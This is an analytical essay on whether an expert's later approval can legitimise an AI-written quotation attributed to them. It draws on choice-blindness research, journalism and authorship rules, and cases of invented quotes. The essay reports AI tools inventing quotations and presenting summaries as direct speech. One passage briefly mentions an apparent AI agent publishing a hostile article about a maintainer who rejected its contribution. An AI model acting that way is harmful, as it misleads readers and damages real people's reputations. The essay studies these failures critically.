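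Critics objected that Lind and colleagues had left out every trial after a participant's first detection. They calculated that people detected 73% of the substitutions when those trials are included. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) replied in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* that people who have caught one substitution start looking for others, whereas the experiment was about ordinary speech. The detection rate for each person's first substitution was 38%. The exclusion seems reasonable for their purpose, but the substitutions were single colour words heard at the moment of speaking, so they are a weak guide to how anyone would react to a recording of an entire invented speech.

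### Noticing and saying nothing

The most serious challenge to all this work is that participants may notice the swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two computer versions of the experiment, with 64 people in total. Each person chose one picture from each of 30 pairs, and for eight pairs the screen later showed the rejected picture as the chosen one. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

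With colour photographs, 41 participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time but later identified 84%. They rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped, so they were not guessing. They also identified 83% of the swaps to which nobody had objected. Their pupils widened more at swapped pictures than at unswapped ones, whether or not they said anything. Ten participants never objected. Nine of them said they thought the false pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen.

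The result was weaker with black-and-white faces, which the original experiment used. The 23 people in that version later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They may have detected some of the others and then forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Choice blindness is probably real but smaller than first reported, and occurs mostly when the options are similar or forgettable and the person was unsure to begin with.

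This correction offers little reassurance to an editor who has a signed approval. A person who approves a sentence in which "may" has become "will" has approved the wrong sentence, whether or not they noticed the change. Someone who missed it needs to read more carefully, while someone who noticed but said nothing needs an easy way to object. Participants who did speak up often waited because they first thought they had pressed the wrong key. A named expert might similarly assume that the editor was working from notes of a conversation she had forgotten.

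### Writing with AI and remembering it

The swapping experiments mostly used pictures and survey answers, but Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used AI-written text. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better answer in each pair, the kind of judgment that companies collect to train language models. On four of the trials, Wu then showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked why. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

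One of them had preferred an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be linked with the Devil. When shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the same person praised its "specific and accurate information". The 9% figure probably underestimates awareness, because Wu counted a detection only if the participant explicitly wrote that the text was the wrong one, and 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness by the end. Participants were also judging a stranger's text for a small payment, with no reputation at stake. Varga would presumably read a sentence accusing her hospital's managers more carefully.

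AI text can also change a reader's opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions that 500 independent judges found in the posts, and it shifted the writers' own answers in a later survey. The study is best read as early evidence that the effect exists. It is a poor guide to the effect's present size because the models of that time were far weaker than today's.

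Someone may also publicly claim AI-generated words as their own while privately feeling that they are not. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, of 30 and 96 people, in which participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text but still refrained from publicly declaring that AI had written it. Personalising the text did not change this, but having more influence over it increased their sense of ownership. Forum moderators have similar doubts about authors who vouch for AI text.

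Memory is another problem, especially when weeks pass before anyone asks. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of 40 short ideas for solving everyday and social problems and wrote a sentence about each, using a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones, and said where each idea and sentence had come from.

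| Who supplied the idea and the sentence | Idea's source correct | Sentence's source correct |
|---|---|---|
| The person supplied both | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, person's sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person's idea, AI sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI supplied both | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The researchers used a statistical model to estimate these probabilities for sentences the participants had worked on. The worst result, 37.7%, is below the 50% expected from guessing. Once people had put an AI idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as theirs. In these mixed cases, their confidence did not indicate whether they were right, and they overestimated their accuracy overall.

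The results for unseen sentences may matter even more for attributed quotations. Participants said they remembered working on 39% of the unseen sentences about problems they had tackled, even though the researchers had put distinctive made-up names in those sentences, compared with 18% for problems they had never tackled. An expert who has often spoken about night shifts could easily read an invented remark on the subject and sincerely recall making it.

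### Two ways to a mistaken yes

Suppose that before Wednesday Varga thought the new rota *might* put patients at risk. The newsletter credits her with saying it *will*, and on Friday she confirms that this is her view. Either reading the sentence changed her mind or she missed the difference.

If it has changed her mind, her reply on Friday accurately reports what she thinks now but not what she thought on Wednesday, and she may not know that anything has changed. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, the first with 140 people, in which false feedback about people's own earlier answers could lastingly shift their political attitudes. The reasons people invented for the false answers contributed to the shift. The participants in *Self-delivered misinformation* later tried to recall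 their original questionnaire answers. Where they had accepted an altered answer, they recalled something different from the original 70% of the time, nearly always in the direction of the alteration, compared with 19% for unaltered answers. So Varga could honestly insist that she had always thought "will" even if she had not.

If she skimmed the line between meetings and approved it because it covered her subject and roughly matched her opinion, she still thinks "might", and the line misstates her view on both days. This mistake is easier to fix, since someone can ask her to reread the sentence, paying attention to the verb.

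The mistakes can also occur together. Varga skims the line and says yes. A manager then demands an explanation, and she defends "will" until she believes it. In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg (2020) identifies this kind of invented reasoning as an important part of how the attitude changes occur.

### Learning what you think from someone else's sentence

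A good reply is that people often discover what they think by reading it well put. A scientist adopts a co-author's wording because it is sharper than her own, and a minister replaces his own paragraph with the speechwriter's. We don't call their views false because someone else worded them first. Hall and colleagues themselves suggest that being ready to change one's mind on a hard moral question can be a kind of openness, and that people who never do invite suspicion. On this reply, Varga's "will" is her considered view, reached with some help.

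Her change of view may well be learning. Learning differs from drift in that the new view depends on reasons, not only on the words having appeared under her name. Two tests would help to show which it is. The first is whether she can say that she has changed her mind, for example, "I used to say 'might', but this made me look at the incident figures again." People whose answers the researchers had altered typically defended the new position as the one they had held all along. The second is whether an equally well-written sentence on the other side would have persuaded her just as easily. If she would have confirmed "The new night rota is safe for patients" had the editor printed that instead, her approval reflects the editor's choice of sentence and is almost no evidence about the rota.

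Chwang left unclear which causes of approval are proper. These questions do not settle that either, but an editor can ask them in practice.

### Flattery, money and the trouble of saying no

Some people approve of words they understand but don't agree with, and flattery is an obvious cause. An invented quotation usually makes its supposed speaker sound clear and brave, and building a chatbot in someone's honour implies that their work matters. Perel was partly flattered by AI Esther, and a less cautious person might have approved of it for that reason alone.

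Payment can distort approval more directly. An expert who is paid only if she approves the text has a financial reason to say yes. A fee for reading it, which she keeps whatever she decides, is much less likely to distort her answer. The same applies to other benefits, such as a speaking invitation, a share of subscriptions or a place on the advisory board.

Once the words are in print, embarrassment and effort also make it easier to approve than to object, partly because objecting implies that someone Varga may have to work with made things up. The producer controls some of this pressure through the wording of his request. "Hope you're happy with how this came out!" invites a polite yes. Loyalty can also make it hard to object. A professor may struggle to tell a former student that his chatbot should come down, and junior staff may find it even harder to tell a hospital director that he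 has misquoted them. None of these pressures shows that a particular yes is false, but a producer who created them has less right to rely on it.

### Checking an approval

The most useful check comes before the person sees the text. The editor asks Varga a neutral question about what she thinks of the new rota and records her answer. He then compares it with the sentence or, better, asks a colleague who did not write the sentence to compare them. If she used "might" in her answer, he has found the difference without relying on her to notice it.

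With later approval this check is often impossible, because the words are already public and she may have read them. The closest substitute is to compare the words with what she said before publication, in papers, interviews, emails or lecture slides. Her approval deserves much more trust if the words match that record than if there is no record. If the record contradicts the words, someone should ask her about the contradiction.

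Altered versions test whether she is reading closely. For one sentence, the editor can send three and ask which of them, if any, she would put her name to:

- The new night rota may put patients at risk.
- The new night rota will put patients at risk.
- The new night rota will put nurses at risk, but probably not patients.

He should not indicate which one he printed, and it has to be easy for her to answer "none of these". If she has already seen the newsletter, the test is weaker, since she may just recognise the printed line.

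With a larger batch, the producer can plant errors to estimate how many the reader misses. Suppose an expert is checking forty quotations, and the producer has altered five so that they contradict things she has published. He tells her that some are altered, but not which. She finds three of the five and also objects to six of the unaltered ones. If real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, she has found about 60% of them, so there are probably around ten, with four still in the batch. Five planted errors give only a rough estimate. A reader who misses 45% of errors still has about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all five (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score does not guarantee that the reader is reliable. The producer must remove the planted versions afterwards. If a system has produced thousands of outputs, the producer also has to decide which ones to sample for checking.

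Warning her is the honest thing to do, and it probably makes her check more reliable. Lind and colleagues excluded later trials because people who knew about the substitutions had begun to look for them. A psychologist studying everyday speech has reason to avoid that vigilance, but an editor who wants his expert to catch mistakes should encourage it.

Asking her to defend the claim is useful but needs care. Just over half of the people in the moral survey defended a reversed answer convincingly, so a fluent defence proves little, and giving one may entrench a view that was never hers. Her defence should add something that the sentence does not contain. "Because the rota is dangerous for patients" only repeats the claim, whereas "Because it puts people on a third consecutive night with eleven hours between shifts" shows that she has a view of her own. It also helps to ask what evidence would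 make her withdraw the claim, after she has stated her opinion unprompted, so that the two answers can be compared.

The last check is to ask her again a few weeks later, when the reaction has died down. The editor should ask the neutral question about the rota without showing her the quotation, because showing it again mainly tests whether she remembers approving it. Asking again helps catch approvals given out of politeness, haste or a good mood. A second yes does not rule out that the text changed her mind, since such changes can last. If she now says "might", the editor should show her both answers and let her choose the wording that stays online.

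An editor need not do all of this for every line. A harmless remark about liking early mornings might need only a clear question and a reply. If a sentence accuses named managers of endangering patients, the editor should at least compare it with her earlier statements. If she has never said anything of the kind, the editor should not treat a one-word email as proof of what she thinks.

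## What an attribution tells its audience, and what later approval can correct

Suppose the editor has made every check he can, and Dr Varga really thinks that the new rota will put patients at risk. Then her approval on Friday is reliable. But on Wednesday he told his readers that she had said so when she had not.

In January 2023 a website called The Enlightened Mindset ran an article asking whether a robot had played Hagrid, the half-giant in the Harry Potter films. It quoted Dr Reuben Binns, whom it called a professor of artificial intelligence at Cambridge, as saying that robots can mimic emotions but cannot feel them as humans do. Binns is a real AI researcher, but he is professor of human-centred computing at Oxford and never made the remark. When the technology news site Futurism asked him about it, he said, "I don't disagree with it — I think I kind of agree with it." He added that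 he would have said something a bit different about robot actors.

If agreement were all that mattered, the site would have made no mistake except about his job.

### Four claims in one name

A name beside a sentence can tell readers any of four things:

- The person said this.
- The person believes this.
- The person stands by this.
- A system modelled on the person produced this.

Varga did not say the sentence, because she had neither spoken nor written it before Wednesday, and nothing she does on Friday can change that. If she types the sentence out in her reply, the editor can honestly quote it from then on as something she wrote on Friday. If she only replies "I agree with it", he still can't quote the sentence as hers, because she wrote only those four words.

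If she already thought on Monday, before the newsletter came out, that the rota would put patients at risk, then it was true on Wednesday that she believed it, even though the editor was guessing. Her reply is evidence of that belief and did not create it. But if the printed sentence persuaded her, she believed it only after reading it.

Standing by a sentence means accepting responsibility for it, which includes defending it when someone challenges it and correcting it if it turns out to be wrong. Varga can accept that responsibility simply by saying she does, and the claim that she stands by the sentence is the only one that later approval itself makes true. It becomes true on Friday, when she approves the sentence. If a manager had called her on Thursday to ask for her reasons, she would not yet have heard of it.

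Approval does not change whether a system modelled on someone produced the words, because that depends only on how the producer made them. A system modelled on Seligman produced Ask Martin's answers from the first day, before he knew that the chatbot existed. The newsletter's editor got the quotation from a general-purpose language model, not one modelled on Varga.

| What readers may take from the name | Varga, after approving on Friday | Binns, after his reply | Seligman, for answers Ask Martin gave before he welcomed it |
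|---|---|---|---|
| The person said this | Still false | Still false | Still false |
| The person believes this | True, perhaps since before Wednesday | Roughly true | Varies from answer to answer |
| The person stands by this | True from Friday | No sign that he does | He recommends the chatbot, but has not vouched for each answer |
| A system modelled on the person produced this | False | No sign that one did | True from the start |

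Binns is a good test because the invented words were harmless and close to his opinion. The site's readers got something near an expert's view on robot actors, which a defender could say is what they wanted. But "I kind of agree" is the sort of thing people say when shown a reasonable sentence, and Binns could presumably have said it about many sentences on the subject. He would have said something different himself, and the article's readers never found out what. He was also telling a reporter how the sentence struck him, not taking responsibility for it.

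*AI Hallucinated Me. If You Are a Writer, It May Hallucinate You* (Sableman, 2026) describes how a clickbait site twice attributed remarks on libel to a lawyer who specialises in it. The first badly misstated the law on what publishers must check. The second was closer to what he had actually written, but that did not entitle the site to use his name, and he had it removed as well, after the site at first refused.

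### When the invented words are also wrong

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, published in May 2026, is about AI's effect on truth. When reporters asked him about several quotations in it, he acknowledged that some were misattributed or "synthetic". He had used ChatGPT and Claude while researching, writing and editing the book, and he said the errors were accidental. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reports a different complaint from each of four people he cited.

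Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, said that the two quotations supposedly from her book *How Emotions Are Made* "don't appear in the book and they are also wrong". In Rosenbaum's version, emotions are not just reactions to truth but the way people construct it, and young people who say that something "feels true" are integrating emotional and social signals. Barrett answered that emotions are not reactions at all, and that she tends to avoid the word "truth" because it is a complicated concept in science. She also said that signals become emotional or social only when the brain makes them so.

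This is the worst outcome for readers. Someone who bought Rosenbaum's book to learn what Barrett thinks would have come away with a theory she rejects and the title of a real book to cite for it. The sentences also sound like a psychologist writing about how the brain makes meaning, so a reader without her training has little chance of spotting the mistake. Readers rely on an expert's name when they can't judge the content themselves. It was luck that Binns turned out to agree, since the same process gave Barrett's readers the opposite of her view.

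Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, said she never made the remark about AI as a mirror of our morality that Rosenbaum attributed to her. She also complained, in cruder terms, that it made her sound stuffy. She did not tell the paper whether she agreed with the remark, and no one should assume an answer for her.

The case of Lee McIntyre, a philosopher at Boston University, was closest to Binns's. He had written the first part of his quotation but not the second, which described falsehood as a way to "displace truth as a societal value". He found the ideas "concordant with my work" and thought someone might say such a thing about his work without the quotation marks. So, in the same email, he accepted the sentence as a paraphrase but denied it as a quotation. Meredith Broussard, who teaches at New York University, had said the words attributed to her, but in a 2023 radio interview, not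 in the book Rosenbaum cited.

A corrected edition would therefore have to give Broussard's line the right source, remove the quotation marks from McIntyre's, and cut Barrett's. It would also have to cut Swisher's unless she says that it reflects her view.

Removing the quotation marks corrects a false quotation only if the person said something to paraphrase. The Dutch newspaper NRC found false or untraceable quotations in 15 of 53 posts in a newsletter about journalism by Peter Vandermeersch, its former editor and a former chief executive of Mediahuis Ireland. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that seven of the people he had cited confirmed to NRC that they had never made the statements. In Press and Democracy's *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools and trusted the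 summaries, and that he should have presented the words as paraphrases.

Emily Bell of Columbia University, one of the people misquoted, did not accept this. He had credited her with the idea that journalism's next frontier was "immersive understanding". When NRC asked whether she had said it, she replied that she hoped not, because it made her "sound like an idiot". In *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), she pointed out that the words could not have been a paraphrase because there was no original statement. She had spent some time searching for one, in case she had said it and forgotten.

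The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) raises the possibilities that AI tools invented whole quotations or that Vandermeersch turned their summaries of people's real views into direct speech. The article treats the second as a further failure of standards, but that error is easier to correct for readers. If the summary is accurate, an editor can restore it to indirect speech and cite the report it came from, without anyone's approval. If the tools invented the quotation, removing the quotation marks leaves an unsupported claim about someone's opinion, and only that person can supply evidence for it.

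In February 2026 the technology news site *Ars Technica* misquoted a source whose real views were easy to find. The story was about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library. He had turned down a contribution from what appeared to be an AI agent, and a hostile article about him then appeared under the agent's name. The story included quotes attributed to Shambaugh's blog that were not in it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Benj Edwards, one of the two writers, had been ill and hurrying, and had used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog by mistake. The site withdrew the story within two days. It later dismissed Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

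The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised to readers and, separately, to Shambaugh. He was right to apologise to both, because Shambaugh could have excused the site only on his own behalf.

### What quotation marks promise

Journalists' rules on quotation mostly concern the claim that someone said something. Their legal background in the United States is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.*, a 1991 Supreme Court libel decision. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued over quotations in Janet Malcolm's magazine profile of him that did not match her tapes. The Court explained that quotation marks ordinarily indicate the speaker's own words rather than the writer's interpretation, which lets readers judge the speaker for themselves and check the writer's conclusions against the evidence.

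An invented quotation takes this away even if its content is accurate. Varga's sentence is part of the editor's own story about the rota, but putting it under a more impressive name makes it look like evidence that readers can use to assess that story.

The Court still accepted that reporters tidy grammar and reconstruct remarks from notes, and held that a speaker has no claim for defamation if the change leaves the meaning materially the same. But it counted what "the manner or fact of expression" conveys as part of that meaning. Even if the sentence matches Varga's opinion exactly, the quotation also implies that she had considered this hospital's rota and decided to criticise it in public, and by Wednesday she had done neither.

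Journalists quote more loosely than the rules allow. *Journalistic quotation accuracy*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes its writer's comparison of press reports of one speech by the American politician Mitt Romney. No two journalists quoted him in the same way, and none quoted him accurately. Readers who put up with that still have reason to object to the newsletter's AI sentence, even if the expert endorses it. Romney gave the speech, so a reader who finds the recording can see roughly how far off a quotation was, whereas Varga's readers have no recording to look for.

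Broadcasters have had to consider invented but plausible quotations for longer, because an editor can make someone appear to say almost anything by cutting tape. PBS's *Handle Quotations with Care*, a memo for producers at the American public broadcaster, rules out joining fragments of an interview into a sentence the speaker never said, even if it sounds like something they might have said. An AI-generated quotation is harder to justify, because every word in the spliced sentence would at least be the speaker's own.

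### Letting sources approve their quotes

Newspapers have also argued about whether sources should approve quotations. In 2012, American political campaigns were routinely asking reporters to submit quotes for approval before printing them. NPR's *New York Times Bans Practice of Allowing Sources to Approve Quotes* (2012) reported that September that the Times had decided to stop. Its executive editor, Jill Abramson, said the practice gave sources too much control over journalism. Under the memo, which Poynter printed in full, reporters had to refuse if a source demanded approval as a condition of an interview. They could still negotiate during the interview about what was on the record, and could later ask to put more on the record.

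The memo calls this "after-the-fact" approval because it came after the interview. In this report's terms it was pre-publication approval, and it concerned words that people had really spoken. The rule doesn't directly cover Varga's case, and Abramson was worried about sources gaining control, which Varga didn't have.

A minister who regrets a remark on Tuesday can't have it taken out of Wednesday's paper, because the quotation records what he said, however he feels about it later. By the same reasoning, a person's later approval can't make a false quotation true.

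Newsroom policies on AI have since added checks that support the same conclusion. CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) found that most newsrooms with such policies explicitly ban generating text or images. Coda Story's *Our policies* lets AI transcribe interviews but has reporters check every published quotation against the original audio. The Washington Times' *AI Policy* forbids using AI to fabricate quotes. The Associated Press's new guidelines require a journalist to review everything an AI tool produces, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). Mediahuis already required direct quotations to represent the actual words spoken, and Vandermeersch admitted breaking that rule. Fisher's rule at *Ars Technica* is that quotations "must always reflect what a source actually said", so a later email approving invented words would not satisfy it.

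A rule guarantees little if nobody applies it. On 14 April 2026 *The New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who had changed parties turncoats. The quotation was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had put in quotation marks. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) notes that the paper soon reminded its freelancers not to submit AI-generated material, although the writer in this case was its own Canada bureau chief. The memo, which Pugliese reproduces in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, also bars freelancers from putting work intended for the paper into AI tools.

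At the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, producers of a documentary about Rolf Harris, the entertainer and convicted sex offender, considered using AI to re-create his voice reading letters he had written. The words would have been his, but viewers might have thought they were hearing him read them. Harris was dead, so he could not approve the re-creation. The producers used real recordings instead.

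### The press release

Press releases are a hard case for the view that a quotation must record something the person said. A hospital press officer writes, "This study will help us to plan safer shifts," and attributes it to Varga, who reads and approves the draft before it goes to the newspapers. Varga never spoke the sentence, so by Fisher's rule it is a fabrication. Yet organisations do this every day, and few people would accuse the press officer of deceiving anyone.

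The best explanation is that Varga makes the statement by having it issued, much as she would sign a letter her assistant drafted. People who receive the letter aren't misled about whether it comes from her, and she can answer if they ask her about it. A newspaper that reprints the line can write that she said it "in a statement", since some readers may otherwise imagine a conversation, which would be a small false impression.

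Convention also helps, because readers are not misled about who said what when they can all see that a writer made up the lines. In *Masson*, the justices noted that readers do not always take quotation marks literally, and gave the example of a television reviewer's imaginary conversation between two executives. It is less certain how many members of the public know how press offices work.

If the press officer uses a language model for the draft, Varga's approval on Tuesday has the same effect on what readers can rely on, although whether it makes her the author is a separate question. The timing of her approval is what matters. Suppose he sends out the release on Wednesday without asking her, and she approves it on Friday. In the letter comparison, the assistant has posted a letter with a signature Varga did not write. She can adopt it when she finds out, but the people who opened it on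 Thursday had no statement from her. The hospital can honestly reissue the release on Friday as a statement she made that day.

The newsletter editor can't rely on this convention even for Friday's readers. An ordinary quotation in a news story suggests that someone interviewed her.

### What AI developers ask of their models

Companies that build language models have published rules on honesty, but these mostly govern what a model tells its user. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models applies its honesty standards to sincere assertions, meaning first-person claims that something is true. It exempts performative assertions, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own view, such as those in a persuasive essay a user requested.

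This distinction makes the rule hard to apply to the editor's request. He knows that he is asking for an invented quotation, so a model that writes one has not deceived him. The sentence becomes a sincere claim about Varga only when the editor prints it. The rule works better for the Poilievre remark, because the reporter wanted to know what a politician had said and the tool presented its own summary as his words.

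Other rules address the people whose names are used. The system prompts, or standing instructions, that Anthropic published for Claude in 2025 told it to avoid persuasive content that attributes made-up quotes to real public figures. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using someone's likeness, including their voice, without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. A printed sentence attributed to a little-known sleep researcher may fall outside both rules. A recording in Varga's cloned voice would more clearly break OpenAI's rule, and even if she approved it on Friday, it would already have confused people who heard it on Wednesday.

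### The days before the yes

The Poilievre remark stayed online for 17 days. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* dates the correction to 1 May. Vandermeersch knew months before NRC's report that some of his quotations were wrong, but he left them up. He called leaving them up his second mistake.

Other people can copy the words before the person approves them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found that an invented quotation attributed to its lawyer Corynne McSherry first appeared on a technology site on 26 June, and that the same journalist used it again in stories on 27 July and 27 August. Bell told NRC that such quotations are often impossible to remove once they are online. If McSherry had approved the June quotation in September, it would already have appeared in three articles, and other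 people might have copied it from them.

Approval also comes too late for the nurse who turned down a shift on Thursday. If Varga then confirms that she agrees, the nurse was right about Varga's opinion, but only by luck, because the nurse would have read the same sentence and turned down the same shift if Varga had disagreed. And if Varga had not yet looked at the rota on Wednesday, the nurse was wrong to believe that an expert had examined it, which probably mattered more to her than Varga's opinion.

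A correction can reach some of these readers. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020), Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely remove the influence of false information, but the remaining effect was small (r = −0.05). Corrections worked less well when people had attributed the false claim to a credible source, when they had seen it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. An invented expert quotation that stays up for weeks can easily meet all three conditions. Corrections worked better when they came from whoever had spread the false claim, which is a reason for the editor to publish one himself rather than leave it to Varga.

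*Debunking* (2017), an earlier meta-analysis of 52 samples by Man-pui Sally Chan, Christopher Jones and colleagues, found that false beliefs persisted more strongly when people had thought of reasons to support them. A nurse who has spent two days explaining to her colleagues why the rota is dangerous has thought of such reasons.

Both analyses mainly concern false facts. Neither had participants learn that an expert agrees with a statement but never made it, which is a more complicated correction and probably easier to misremember as plain confirmation. Participants in experiments also see the correction, while many newsletter readers won't. If 400 people read the quotation on Wednesday and 100 of them open the page again after Friday, even a perfect correction on that page leaves 300 who think Varga spoke to the editor. The editor would do better to put the correction in the next issue,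 where the original readers are likely to see it.

### Wording an attribution that was approved late

The note that *The New York Times* added to its story is a good model. The longer version, reproduced by Willison (2026), tells readers what was false, how it happened and what Poilievre did say. It explains that the remark was an AI-generated summary that the tool had presented as a quotation, and it faults the reporter for not checking. It also says that the story now quotes a speech Poilievre gave in April, in which he did not use the word "turncoats".

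The newsletter should do the same, and genuine new words from Varga are the best replacement. If she would rather keep the sentence as it is, the editor could print it without quotation marks, followed by a note:

- "We published this sentence on Wednesday 4 March as a quotation from Dr Ines Varga. An AI system wrote it at our request. Dr Varga had not said it or seen it. She read it on Friday 6 March and told us that she agrees with it and is willing to stand by it."

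Leaving out any part of this would mislead readers. Without the date of approval, they would assume she had approved it before publication. Without the second sentence, they would think she or the editor had written it. "Willing to stand by it" should appear only if he asked her that and she said yes.

If she agrees with part of it, as McIntyre did, the editor should report her view as he now understands it:

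- "Dr Varga told us on Friday 6 March that she thinks the new rota may put patients at risk. On Wednesday 4 March we attributed a stronger statement to her, which an AI system had written. She did not make it."

If she says only that she doesn't mind, he has no evidence that she holds the view and should take her name off the sentence. The correction can then be short:

- "On Wednesday 4 March we published an AI-generated sentence as a quotation from Dr Ines Varga. She did not say it, and we have removed it."

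It would be unfair to add that she "raised no objection", since readers would take that as support for the claim about the rota.

A chatbot needs a different line, which should appear beside every answer, because people will copy answers one at a time:

- "An AI system trained on Dr Varga's published work generated this answer. Dr Varga approved the use of her name for the system on 6 March. She has not read this answer."

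Vaguer phrases do harm. The worst is "Dr Varga has confirmed the quotation", since it would persuade even sceptical readers that the interview took place. "AI-assisted" might mean that a program checked her spelling. Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Core principles* promises disclosures that describe what the AI was used for. For an attributed sentence, that means stating plainly that the AI produced the words.

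The editor should keep the dated note online for as long as the sentence stays up. If Varga sees new incident figures in June and withdraws her support, the editor can add that date beneath the first one, so a reader in July will know when she held the view and when she gave it up.

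## Whether approval makes a person the author

When a press officer drafts a statement and Dr Varga approves it before it goes out, it counts as her statement. The newsletter's editor may hope that her email on Friday likewise made his AI-written sentence hers. Whether it did depends on what makes someone an author, which several professions have had to work out because they print names on text that other people wrote.

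### Speeches, memoirs and medical papers

Ted Sorensen drafted many of John F. Kennedy's speeches, and people who knew this still treated the speeches as Kennedy's. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles that one speaker usually fills: voicing the words, choosing them and holding the position they express. Sorensen chose many of the words, but Kennedy could change any line before speaking, and he publicly committed himself to the speeches by delivering them.

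Ronald Reagan's spokesman Larry Speakes went much further. At the 1985 Geneva summit, he gave reporters remarks supposedly made by Reagan to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In a memoir three years later, Speakes admitted that he had made them up without Reagan's knowledge. He wrote and spoke for the president every day, and Reagan might well have been happy to say those things. But reporters wanted to know what one leader had said to the other, and speaking on Reagan's behalf did not entitle Speakes to invent part of their conversation.

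Someone who buys a footballer's ghostwritten memoir mostly wants to know what happened in the dressing room. A ghostwriter who has interviewed him at length can supply that, and the sentences matter less. Kennedy's *Profiles in Courage* is a more awkward case because it won the 1957 Pulitzer Prize for biography. Sorensen later said that he had written first drafts of most of the chapters. Kennedy certainly approved the book and took responsibility for its contents, but the prize was also for the research and writing, and he could not earn credit for those by approving someone else's work.

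The same arrangement has misled doctors. Court documents made public in 2009 showed that ghostwriters paid by the drug company Wyeth had played a major part in 26 papers favourable to hormone treatment for the menopause. Academics had put their names to the papers. A doctor who saw a professor's name would have assumed that the professor had weighed the evidence independently of the manufacturer.

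The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes rules on authorship for medical journals. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
- drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
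- final approval of the version to be published;
- agreement to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Authorship of a paper requires final approval, but approval alone is not enough. Suppose Varga designs a study of night shifts and analyses the results, and a colleague drafts the paper. If she reviews the draft critically, approves it and accepts accountability, she is an author even if she typed none of it. If a company instead ran the study and hired a firm to write it up, she would not be an author even if she read the paper closely, agreed with every line, approved it and accepted full accountability, because she did none of the research.

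A person who only helps with the writing is listed in the acknowledgements, not as an author, and AI writing help is acknowledged there too. ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. *Use of AI by Authors* requires humans to disclose their use of AI, review and edit what it produced, and take responsibility for all of it. Failure to disclose may count as misconduct. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* also makes authors responsible for any computer-generated material in their papers. Under these rules, a scientist can take responsibility for sentences she did not write, but she can't claim to have written them.

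ICMJE's rules also bear on late approval. Authors can ask a journal to add a name after publication, but the editors should seek an explanation and a signed statement from every listed author and the person being added. That person must still meet the four conditions. ICMJE also advises editors to require written permission from everyone a paper acknowledges, because readers may infer that those people endorse its conclusions. By that standard, the newsletter's editor should have asked Varga before thanking her for her help, let alone before quoting her.

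### A speech from prison

Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, had been in jail since August 2023 when his party, the PTI, ended an online rally that December with a four-minute speech in a clone of his voice. According to Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023), the party said that Khan had sent a shorthand script through his lawyers, who expanded it. Deccan Herald's *Jailed Pak ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI-crafted speech to call for votes* reports that party officials also said he had approved a written version. According to the German broadcaster DW, a caption labelled the audio an "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes".

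If the party's account is right, Khan's speech is close to ordinary speechwriting. He supplied the substance, other people worked on the wording, he approved the result before anyone heard it, and software voiced it because he could not. The caption disclosed the AI voice, but viewers could not tell from it how much the lawyers had added. The case for attributing the words to him is weaker because the evidence of his approval came from the people who made the speech, whereas a free politician can confirm a speech by answering a reporter's question the next day.

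Khan could adopt some parts of the speech more easily than others. The voice said that his determination was very strong that day. Whoever drafted the line, only Khan could check it, and by approving it he vouched for his own state of mind. The voice also said that party members were being kidnapped. Khan could not have seen that from a cell, but party leaders often base their statements on what their staff tell them, and listeners know it.

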